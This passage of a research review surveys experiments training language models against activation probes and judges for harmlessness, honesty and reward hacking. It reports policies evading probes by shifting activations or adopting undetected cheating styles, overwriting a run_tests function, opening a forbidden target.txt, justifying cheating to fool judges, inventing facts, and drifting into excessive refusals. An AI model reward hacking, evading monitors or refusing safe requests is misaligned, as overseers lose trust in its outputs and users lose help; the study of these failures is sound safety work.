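−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and π₀ and π are the model before and after training. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The probe doesn't appear in this formula. It chose the pairs once, from the untrained model's activations, so the policy could learn only those errors of the probe that already showed up among five ordinary replies.

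In a second method, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to predict toxic comments and added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss as a penalty. The probe's weights stayed fixed, and gradients passed through it. The table includes versions of both methods with ten probes. They trained the held-out probes beforehand but did not use them in the model's training.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of refitted probes |
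|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

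Each toxicity rate comes from 100 prompts and a single training run, and the three DPO models differ by at most four toxic replies. Training on pairs chosen by the probe probably reduced toxicity, but it's unclear from these results whether they worked better or worse than pairs chosen by the classifier.

Surprisingly, probes performed worse after the model was trained on the classifier's pairs than after it was trained on a probe's. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO on probe-chosen pairs rewards the model for keeping the features that distinguish the two replies in each pair. Noise is a simpler explanation. A refitted probe should do at least as well as an old one, but it did worse after training on the classifier's pairs, perhaps because the trained model produced few toxic replies to learn from. Fel and colleagues later found no such damage when they ran DPO on larger models with pairs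 chosen by a text-based judge. The original harmfulness probe's AUROC was 0.87 before training and 0.86 to 0.87 afterward.

The direct penalty barely changed the model's behaviour, probably because the comments in the training set were fixed. Training could lower the penalty only by changing the activations those comments produced, and nothing in the penalty made toxic text less likely. In a comparison of three ways to combine ten probes, the average toxicity rate was 37% both at the weakest penalty setting and at one a thousand times stronger. Wehner and Fritz believe that training mostly lowered all the scores together, which moves the threshold but leaves the ranking unchanged.

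### A fixed probe and one that follows the model

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon and colleagues, applies a probe to answers that a model writes during training. They used two models that comply with most harmful requests: Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had refusal training, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed.

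1. The model answers eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, writing up to 256 tokens for each.
2. A probe at layer 19 gives every token of the answers a score z, where a positive score means harmful. The loss is the average of max(0, 1 + z), known as a hinge loss.
3. The gradient passes through the probe into the activations and changes the model's weights. A KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary harmless exchanges.
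4. In some runs, the researchers then refit the probe. They use the changed model's activations on the same 1,500 labelled answers as before and start from the probe's previous weights.

A token with a score of 2 has a loss of 3, one with a score of −0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and one with a score of −1 or less has a loss of zero. The total loss is therefore zero only when every token is on the safe side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, but it doesn't specify what the answer should contain.

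With a fixed probe, the loss fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40. Harmfulness is an automated judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how much an answer helps with a harmful request. Plots show that the activations of harmful and harmless answers both moved in the direction −w until they were on the safe side of the boundary. The groups were still separable, but the fixed probe no longer flagged the harmful one.

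Refitting the probe prevents this evasion. If all activations move by the same amount, the new boundary moves with them and harmful answers get high scores again. Over 50 steps, the updated probe's direction rotated by up to about 90 degrees. The loss could stay low only if the model's answers produced activations like those of harmless text. Later layers compute the next word from these activations, which is probably why the answers themselves changed.

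The next table gives harmfulness on 40 requests that Libon and colleagues didn't use in training or in choosing which step of each run to evaluate. The 16-boundary detector applies a non-linear transformation to each token's activation, then flags the token if the result crosses any of 16 linear boundaries.

| Training signal | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Linear probe, fixed | 0.61 | 0.53 |
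| Linear probe, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Linear probe, refitted from scratch each step | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 16-boundary detector, fixed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 16-boundary detector, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DPO on 750 labelled pairs | 0.15 | 0.52 |

A more complex detector did not help when it was kept fixed, so the failure was not due to the simplicity of a linear boundary. Small differences between the updated versions mean little, because the Llama model trained against an updated linear probe scored 0.22 in one test and 0.35 in another with the same 40 requests.

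After training, new linear probes could still detect harmfulness. Their AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 in the models trained with updated detectors, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. New probes could also detect harmfulness after training with a fixed probe, which had failed to change the behaviour. A new probe's success therefore gives no evidence about whether the model has stopped producing harmful output.

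Libon and colleagues also show the refitted probe's scores on a dessert recipe that the trained model wrote in response to a request about bombs. The highest scores fell on the word "bomb", which they take as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable. But the recipe is harmless, so a probe that responds only to the word would give the same result.

The new behaviour was easy to undo. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of the Llama model trained against the 16-boundary detector from 0.09 to 0.83. The same fine-tuning raised the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusal training intact, only from 0.11 to 0.12. Libon and colleagues suggest that further training may override the small update that had made the model safer, but they didn't test this.

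### Training for honesty

For honesty, Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes on 16 layers. They trained the probes on Liars' Bench, a collection of model answers, some honest and others written under instructions to deceive. They then tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. An answer counts as honest if it doesn't contradict that belief.

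The share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, to 0.70 with the non-linear 16-boundary detector and to 0.75 with a linear detector of the same size. One prompt asked for an article claiming that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, with evidence from whistleblowers. The original model invented the whistleblowers, while the model trained against the non-linear detector replied that there was no credible evidence for the claim.

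Some of the gain may come from selection. The researchers tested up to 30 steps of each run on these 100 prompts and reported the most honest step that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability. With 100 prompts, each reading has a standard error of about 0.05, and the best of 30 independent readings would exceed the true value by about 0.10 on average. The actual inflation should be smaller, because readings on the same prompts are not independent. Even 0.10 would explain only part of the improvement, but it is larger than the difference between any two adjacent detectors.

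New linear probes separated honest from dishonest answers almost perfectly after training, with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on data like the probes' own training set. On MASK, the AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards. The probes improved behaviour on MASK even though they only roughly separated honest from dishonest answers there.

### A reward in place of a gradient

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmlessness experiment with the same two models, training data and KL penalty, but used the probe's score as a reward. The probe was a difference-of-means direction at layer 19, computed from harmful and safe answers. In one version, they took the activations from the current policy and recomputed the direction after every update. In the other, they took both the activations and the direction from a frozen copy of the original model.

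Each token's penalty was the sum of the harm scores from that token onwards, with later scores weighted less. Training then made tokens with high penalties less probable, without passing gradients through the harm scores.

On the 100 requests that Fel and colleagues used to choose the best step of each run, the frozen-copy reward cut harmfulness from about 0.70 to 0.01 in both models. Training through an updated probe, as Libon and colleagues had done, brought harmfulness to 0.16 in Mistral and 0.19 in Llama. The next table uses requests not used for that choice. The original probe was trained on the model before fine-tuning and applied unchanged afterwards.

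| Training signal | Harmfulness (Mistral, Llama) | AUROC of original probe (Mistral, Llama) | Safe requests answered (Mistral, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73, 0.72 | 0.87, 0.87 | 91%, 89% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by a text judge | 0.38, 0.52 | 0.86, 0.87 | 91%, 90% |
| Loss through an updated probe | 0.21, 0.30 | 0.64, 0.52 | 91%, 86% |
| Reward from the policy's activations | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.84, 0.85 | 72%, 73% |
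| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.85 | 67%, 81% |

The model rewarded with the frozen copy refused more safe requests than the one trained through the probe, 14% to 20% compared with 2% to 10% on the prompts used for selection. Fel and colleagues had ruled out any step with more than 20% refusals on these prompts, and Mistral was exactly at that limit. On unseen safe prompts, Mistral refused a third. They describe the effect as a few more refusals, which understates the increase for Mistral.

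They also tried more settings for the reward than for the probe loss, so comparing each method's best result favours the reward. But this advantage can't explain the whole gap. With the frozen copy, Mistral met their requirements at every reward strength from 0.25 to 4, and its harmfulness was never above 0.09. With the probe loss, no setting that met the same requirements brought harmfulness below 0.15. They ran each setting only once.

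Part of the advantage came from the choice of direction rather than the use of a reward. When Fel and colleagues replaced the difference of means with a trained linear probe on the same frozen copy, harmfulness on answers that they forced to begin by agreeing to the request rose from 0.04 for Mistral and 0.02 for Llama to between 0.31 and 0.44. They argue that a reward should follow the direction in which harmfulness changes the activations, and that a trained probe may point elsewhere, as Marks and Tegmark had found for truth.

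The effect on the original probe is easier to attribute. Training with gradients through the probe cut its AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the researchers refitted the training probe during training. Using the same probe as a reward left the AUROC at 0.84 to 0.86. The researchers also added a fixed probe's hinge loss to a method that changed only word probabilities, which lowered the original probe's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

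In these runs too, a new linear probe could still detect harmfulness, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 after 50 updates. By then the original probe ranked answers so poorly that changing its threshold would not have fixed it. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, so harmful answers tended to score lower than safe ones.

The rotation of the harmfulness direction doesn't explain the damage. Training through the probe rotated the difference-of-means direction by up to 62 degrees in Mistral, but training with the frozen-copy reward also rotated it by about 50 degrees, and the original probe still worked. If that probe had pointed exactly along the original direction, a 50-degree rotation would have lowered its AUROC to about 0.77 under simple assumptions. Its AUROC stayed at 0.84, which means that much of the movement must have been in directions that don't affect the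 probe's score.

### Two meanings of "frozen"

The two harmlessness studies froze different things, though their results on freezing seem to conflict. Libon and colleagues fixed the probe's weights w and b while the activations it scored came from a model in training, and they found that the frozen probe fails. Fel and colleagues also fixed the model that produced the activations, and they got their best results with this frozen copy.

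In the earlier two-number example, w = (3, 4) and b = −5, so an activation of (3, 1) scores 8 and has a hinge loss of 9. Training can move the activation to (1.92, −0.44) without changing the text, which lowers the score to 5.76 − 1.76 − 5 = −1 and the loss to zero. A frozen copy of the model would still compute (3, 1) for that text, giving a score of 8 however much the policy's own activations had changed, so the policy can lower that score only by writing different text.

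Fel and colleagues confirmed the failure that Libon and colleagues had reported. When they trained through a fixed probe on the policy's own activations, harmfulness stalled at 0.53 to 0.62. Applying the probe to a frozen copy of the model avoids this failure, as does computing a reward from the policy's own activations, but only the frozen copy also rules out accidental drift.

### What the policies wrote to satisfy the score

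A policy fools a harmfulness probe if it still gives harmful answers and the probe scores them as safe. If its answers are harmless but nobody would want them, the probe has scored them correctly and the problem is the training goal. Training through a fixed probe clearly fooled it, since the loss was zero and the answers still helped with harmful requests.

Most of the strange outputs in the other runs came from a badly specified goal. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model trained by Libon and colleagues explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A request for fake customer reviews produced a promising opening line and then the numbers from 1 to 61. Other answers repeated one sentence or changed the subject. At the steps Libon and colleagues selected, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests, while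 disrupted text made up a large share, especially from Mistral.

None of these answers would help anyone do harm, so their low scores are correct. The training contained no example of a good response to a harmful request. The KL penalty kept answers normal only on harmless exchanges, so the policy could produce nonsense elsewhere. Because the probe was trained on ordinary answers, its low scores on nonsense may be correct only by chance.

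Fake compliance is harder to classify. In one case, the model presented a script as cryptocurrency-mining malware, but the code relied on functions that don't exist. The judge counts such an answer as harmless because it wouldn't work. A developer who wanted the model to refuse openly would count it as a failure, but a harmfulness probe wouldn't be expected to penalise it.

When the probe read a frozen copy of the model, the problem appeared in the text of the answers instead. Fel and colleagues continued these runs for 400 updates on Mistral and 1,000 on Llama. Harmfulness stayed at 0.01 and the original probe still had an AUROC of about 0.85. But the answers to harmful requests had grown to the 256-token limit and consisted of long moralising passages or chains of refusals. Asked for a defamatory article about a president, Mistral wrote that it was not a lawyer and strongly condemned illegal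 activities. The share of safe requests answered fell to 40% for Mistral and 58% for Llama.

Again the score was mostly right, because sermons and refusals of safe requests are harmless. The reward had no term for usefulness, and the KL penalty wasn't strong enough to make up for that over a long training run. A more accurate harmfulness probe wouldn't have helped, since it would also give these answers low scores.

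Training through the probe exploited a different gap. Fel and colleagues left a token out of the loss if its activation was more than twice as long as the median in the original model. Activations grew during training until some passed this limit, after which the hinge loss had no direct effect on them. The loss could therefore be low because the policy had moved its activations past the limit. This counts as fooling the probe because the loss ignored tokens past the limit whether or not their text was harmful. The text from these long runs was badly degraded, and one of Mistral's answers was almost entirely fragments and stray letters.

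The two studies also seem to disagree about how badly training through an updated probe harms answers to safe requests. Libon and colleagues found that their models refused at most 6% of these requests. In Fel and colleagues' version, the models answered only 36% to 52% of them after 50 updates. Much of the difference comes from which training step each figure describes. Libon and colleagues tested the step with the lowest harmfulness among those that kept 95% of general ability, whereas Fel and colleagues' figures describe the end of the run. At their own selected steps, Fel and colleagues also found few refusals. The measures may differ too, since an off-topic reply neither refuses the request nor answers it.

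Honesty training did not cause this breakdown. Libon and colleagues found that answers to MASK prompts stayed coherent and on topic, and that they improved by correcting false premises or admitting things the original model had concealed. Qwen3-14B could already answer the same questions honestly when nobody pressured it, so training only had to make an existing behaviour more common. The two models in the harmlessness experiments rarely refused anything before training, and the probe gave them no example of how to decline. This fits Nanda's argument that a policy is less likely to exploit a probe when it has an easy, honest way to score well, although the honesty experiment also used a different model, more layers and fewer training steps.

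## What happened when a probe was added to a task reward

In the harmlessness experiments, the probe supplied the whole safety signal and nothing rewarded useful answers, so policies drifted into nonsense or moralising. A second reward can prevent nonsense, but it can also reward the behaviour the probe is meant to discourage.

### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, came closest to using a probe to reward truthfulness. They trained Gemma-3-12B on questions that need long factual answers on subjects such as biology and law. Their system works in four steps.

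1. A probe finds the words in an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination, meaning a false claim that the model made up.
3. If the probability is high, the policy sees the claim again in a separate prompt. It chooses to keep, retract or correct the claim and writes a response.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. A retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a correction must also supply a true replacement.

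All four probes use attention pooling and were fitted to labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which checked claims by searching the web. The reward is the third or fourth probe's score multiplied by two ratings that the original Gemma gives the text, for legibility and for staying on topic. Gibberish that scored 0.95 on the probe but 0.1 for legibility would get a reward of at most 0.095. During training, the reward probes use activations from a frozen copy of the original model.

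After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of these 58 points, 10 came from the policy's ordinary answers, which the reward never scored directly, and 13 came from successful corrections and retractions. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which seems to make the policy more careful about later claims. Much of the benefit didn't require training on the reward, since the original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations when the same detection and insertion were added. The 58% figure also depends on sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to select the best.

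Prasad and colleagues checked for several ways the policy could have exploited the reward. One was reducing hallucinations by making fewer claims, but the trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training. In 1,000 blind comparisons, Gemini chose the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on ten standard benchmarks barely changed; the largest drop was two points, on MMLU. The reward probes selected good corrections about as well from the trained policy's activations as from the original model's.

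The strongest evidence against exploitation is that Gemini judged more of the corrections successful as training went on. But Gemini had also labelled the probes' training data, using the same prompts and tools. If it consistently accepted a certain kind of false correction, the probes could learn that mistake, the policy could exploit it, and the evaluation would not detect it. Manual audits reduce this risk. Prasad and colleagues conclude that the policy found it easier to learn to correct claims than to evade the probes, but they acknowledge that longer training might change this.

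### A puzzle with a forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues tested a harder case, in which the task reward favours cheating, whereas nothing in the previous reward favoured hallucination. Qwen3.5-9B had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The prompt gave only a range containing the target. A file called target.txt held the exact value, but the instructions forbade opening it. A solution on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n, so solving the problem on the first attempt earned 1 and on the fifth 0.84. The model could find the target by opening the file or by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

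Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of responses to each prompt and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Fel and colleagues subtracted a probe penalty from each response's task reward r:

r′ = r − λ_g · (M − M̄)/σ(M), with λ_g = 0.4 · min(1, σ_g/σ_ref).

M is the highest probe score at any token in the response, and M̄ and σ(M) are the mean and standard deviation of M over the group of 32. σ_g is the standard deviation of the group's task rewards, and σ_ref is the value of σ_g at the start of training.

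Suppose eight of the 32 responses peek and have M = 5, while the rest have M = 1. At full strength, the penalty subtracts 0.69 from the reward of each response that peeked and adds 0.23 to each of the others. Peeking and solving the task on the first attempt then earns 0.31, compared with 1.07 for an honest solution on the fifth. If every response in the group earns the same task reward, λ_g is zero and the policy gains nothing by lowering the probe's score. This limits the pressure to exploit the probe once the policy has solved the task. It also means the penalty has to work early, because it would vanish if all 32 responses peeked and solved the task on the first attempt.

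Fel and colleagues also tested the trained policies, without further training, on chess puzzles in which a forbidden file contained the best move. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Training on the number puzzle | Peeking (numbers) | Honest solutions (numbers) | Peeking (chess) | Honest solutions (chess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 15% | – | 30% | 26% |
| Task reward only | 100% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
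| Penalty from the policy's own activations | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty from a frozen model's activations | near 0% | 96–98% | at most 0.4% | 71% |

With the task reward alone, peeking became universal within about ten updates. A penalty based on a random direction made no difference, so the probe's direction mattered. Dropping the responses that peeked, without penalising them, worked in only one of three runs.

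Some of the honest solutions to the number puzzle may depend on the lowest-number rule, but the policies also became better at chess, where that rule is useless. The untrained model peeked in 30% of puzzles and solved 26% honestly, which is about 37% of those where it didn't peek. The penalised policies almost never peeked and solved at least 48%. The higher chess score in the last row isn't clear evidence that freezing the reader helps, because the frozen model, Qwen3.6-35B, was also much larger.

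One version of the penalty let gradients pass through the probe. That policy also stopped peeking, but the training damaged the probe as a monitor. By update 150, the original probe's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on peeking and on permitted actions, where guessing gives 0.5) had fallen from 0.98 to 0.57. Without these gradients, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Fel and colleagues used the same texts throughout, so the whole drop came from changes in the activations, though some of it may only be a shifted threshold. A refitted probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 in every case.

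### When the policy learned to evade the probe

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, had much less success. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, with 3 points for passing all the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. The system checked answers by calling a function named run_tests, and a response could cheat by replacing that function with its own. The probe was trained on examples of deception, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance in other settings. On programming responses it had an AUROC of 0.84, and at the chosen threshold it caught 51% of the cheating with 9.6% false alarms. Each alarm deducted 3 points from the reward. Most of the ten runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than the model did before this training.

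The type of error mattered more than the error rate. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by taking the correct labels and flipping some at random. If such a monitor is 90% accurate, cheating gets an average reward of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt with a 35% chance of success gets 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Because the errors are random, the policy can't make detection less likely by changing how it cheats. A real probe consistently misses some styles of cheating, and a policy that learns one of them gets the full 3.5 points every time. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

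The policies first evaded the probe through their text, by learning forms of cheating that the probe already misclassified from the original model's activations. Their own activations changed only later. Wong and colleagues measured this change by running the probe on both models' activations for the same text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.24 lower on average for the policy's activations. The change was concentrated at layer 22, where the probe was applied, and at nearby layer 18. It was absent at layer 9, and scores rose slightly at layers 27 and 35.

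No gradients passed through the probe in these runs, so indirect drift alone can evidently be large enough to mislead a probe. In the number puzzle, however, the original probe held up fairly well without gradients, perhaps partly because it was accurate enough to stop the cheating within about ten updates, before evasion could become useful.

Results from a second probe complicate that explanation. Wong and colleagues trained it on cheating from three earlier programming runs. When they repeated those runs with this probe as a penalty, the policies didn't cheat and their activations didn't drift. In seven new runs, the penalty also suppressed cheating, but the policies' activations drifted by 0.32. A policy's activations can therefore move away from a probe even while its behaviour improves.

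### Longer responses and stronger penalties

In early experiments, Wong and colleagues tried simple probes that read the last token or averaged over all tokens. Responses grew longer during training, and the policies easily evaded these probes. Wong and colleagues give no figures, but the averaging probes probably failed because the longer responses diluted the signal, in the same way that a long prompt hides a harmful request.

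The researchers switched to a probe with attention pooling, which depends less on length, and used this kind of probe for all the results above. The change removed one easy way to evade the probe, but the policies learned other ways to evade it.

Strengthening the penalty reduced cheating but increased drift. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs ended up producing useless code, such as a function that returned its input unchanged. The probe gave such code a score near zero, so it received a higher reward than an honest but incorrect attempt that set off the probe.

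Dropping flagged responses instead of penalising them prevented drift, but the policies still learned the cheating that the probe missed. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in cheating. The labels counted a response as cheating only if its solution was wrong, so training still reinforced responses that replaced the tests and also solved the problem. Removing an example gives the policy no signal about what was wrong with it, which may also be why removal usually failed in the number puzzle.

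### Discounting reward by a shortcut score

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used a more general probe on a similar programming task. They computed a difference-of-means direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code. One sentence in each pair describes gaming a metric, such as closing support tickets without fixing the problem, and the other describes doing the job properly. This "shortcut" direction separated cheating from other responses with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions representing verbosity, formality and code style.

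They standardised the shortcut scores within each group of responses to get z. If a response's z was above zero, they multiplied its reward by

1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)),

and then computed how far each response was above or below the group's average, known as its advantage. With α = 1, successful cheating with z = 1 keeps 27% of its 3.5 points, or 0.94. This is still more than the 0.5 points for code that compiles but fails. With α = 2 the multiplier is −0.46, so the same cheating costs 1.6 points. In fact, at α = 2 no response with an above-average shortcut score can earn a positive reward, even if its solution is correct. This probably explains why cheating by Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model, fell from 84% to 25% as α rose from 1 to 2 and then levelled off.

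The table compares this discount with other interventions. Wu and Tang measured cheating when the tests could be edited and honest solutions when the tests were locked.

| Training | Cheating (Phi-4-mini) | Cheating (Llama 3.2 3B) | Problems solved honestly (Phi, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% | 1.2%, 1.9% |
| Shortcut score subtracted from reward | 64.8% | 47.8% | 4.2%, 3.0% |
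| Penalty from a language model reading the output | 31.6% | 23.6% | 8.1%, 4.3% |
| Reward multiplied by the shortcut discount | 24.9% | 15.1% | 12.0%, 5.1% |
| No access to the tests during training | 2.5% | 1.9% | 15.2%, 6.8% |

Wu and Tang report that they read the activation at the prompt's last token. All the responses to a prompt share that activation, so it couldn't distinguish between them. The scores presumably came from the responses instead. Wu and Tang didn't test whether the discount had taught the policies to cheat without activating the shortcut direction. That direction barely changed during ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without access to the tests, but ordinary training didn't reward either model for avoiding it.

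### What a probe adds to reading the output

Detecting the cheating in these puzzle and programming tasks does not require a probe. A text search for a redefined run_tests function or a command that opens target.txt would find it, and a developer who knew about the loophole would close it. The comparisons in the number puzzle also leave out a penalty based on such a search, so the probe might have beaten the removal of peeking responses only because a penalty works better than removal.

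A probe is more valuable if it can detect cheating that nobody anticipated. Wu and Tang's sentences about gaming metrics included no examples of replacing tests. One of Fel and colleagues' directions came from other software tasks and still stopped the policy from opening the forbidden file. A language model that reads the output doesn't need a description of the loophole in advance either. Wu and Tang's model was given only a general question about cheating and did almost as well as their discount.

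But a policy can fool a language-model judge too. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, policies trained against a judge learned to justify their cheating. The share of cheating responses that added an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%. In three of the runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points, and that of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 points. A probe would be useful alongside a judge if the two made different mistakes, but none of these experiments used both to penalise a policy.

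There is a stronger case for using a probe when the output doesn't reveal the answer, as with factual claims. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 steps and estimated that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. When used to choose the best of 256 responses to each flagged claim, the probes also had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. Gemma's activations contained information about the quality of a correction that its ratings didn't reflect.

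### A reward that pays for invented detail

A biography-writing task produced the opposite result for hallucination. Wong and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-4B for quality, accuracy and the number of factual claims, with the number of claims counting double. Without a monitor, the policy filled its biographies with invented dates and names, and the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. A hallucination probe had caught 68% of such biographies in saved examples, but it caught only about 30% during training. Even after Wong and colleagues lowered the probe's threshold, made the task easier and dropped flagged responses, accuracy stayed at 11%. A stronger language-model judge raised accuracy to 32%, and training without the double weight on the number of claims gave 49%.

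Several differences could explain why Prasad and colleagues succeeded. Their probe for false claims was trained on Gemma's own answers and had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.68 for the biography probe. Their reward probes also used activations from a frozen, larger model. Most importantly, nothing in their reward favored invented detail. Adding a bonus for detail to their reward would show how much this last difference mattered.

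A weak probe can still be useful. In Wong and colleagues' third task, the reward gave half credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. A sycophancy probe with an AUROC of 0.65 had no effect at its original threshold. After the researchers lowered the threshold, made the questions easier and dropped flagged responses, this agreement fell by about 22 points, to the level of policies trained without the half credit. In a test on saved examples, the probe flagged 48% of acceptable responses at the lower threshold. The policy could still earn full credit by answering correctly, whereas in the biography task the easiest way to earn more was to invent details.

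### Truthfulness without an outside check

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, shows what can happen when a probe replaces an exact check. The probe predicted whether a 0.5-billion-parameter model had solved a number puzzle, with an AUROC of 0.98. When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the whole reward, the score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 over 100 updates, while the share of correct solutions fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, every response came to use phrases typical of careful reasoning, whether or not the arithmetic was right.

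Multiplying the probe's score by the result of an exact check prevented the collapse, because a wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1. No such check exists for most factual claims. Prasad and colleagues' ratings for legibility and relevance can block nonsense, but not a fluent, relevant falsehood that the probe accepts.

When someone can pay to check claims, spot checks could reveal that the policy is exploiting the probe. At Prasad and colleagues' estimated prices, checking 1% of the responses with Gemini would cost about $3,400, nearly as much as running the probes on all of them. A random sample of 200 claims is enough to estimate the share that are true to within about seven percentage points, and so to notice a fall like the one Yeung and Ramaswamy found. The checks would have to continue throughout training, because in the first of Yeung and Ramaswamy's runs the probe's score and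 the true accuracy stayed close together for about 30 updates before they diverged. The other experiments used policies with at most 12 billion parameters and ran for a few hundred updates, so finding no exploitation at the end of one is only weak evidence that a much longer run would avoid it.

For claims that nobody can check, developers would have to train the probe on checkable claims and hope that it transfers. The probe's score would rise during the policy's training whether the policy was becoming more truthful or only better at producing falsehoods that the probe classifies as true, and developers could not tell which by spot-checking the claims.
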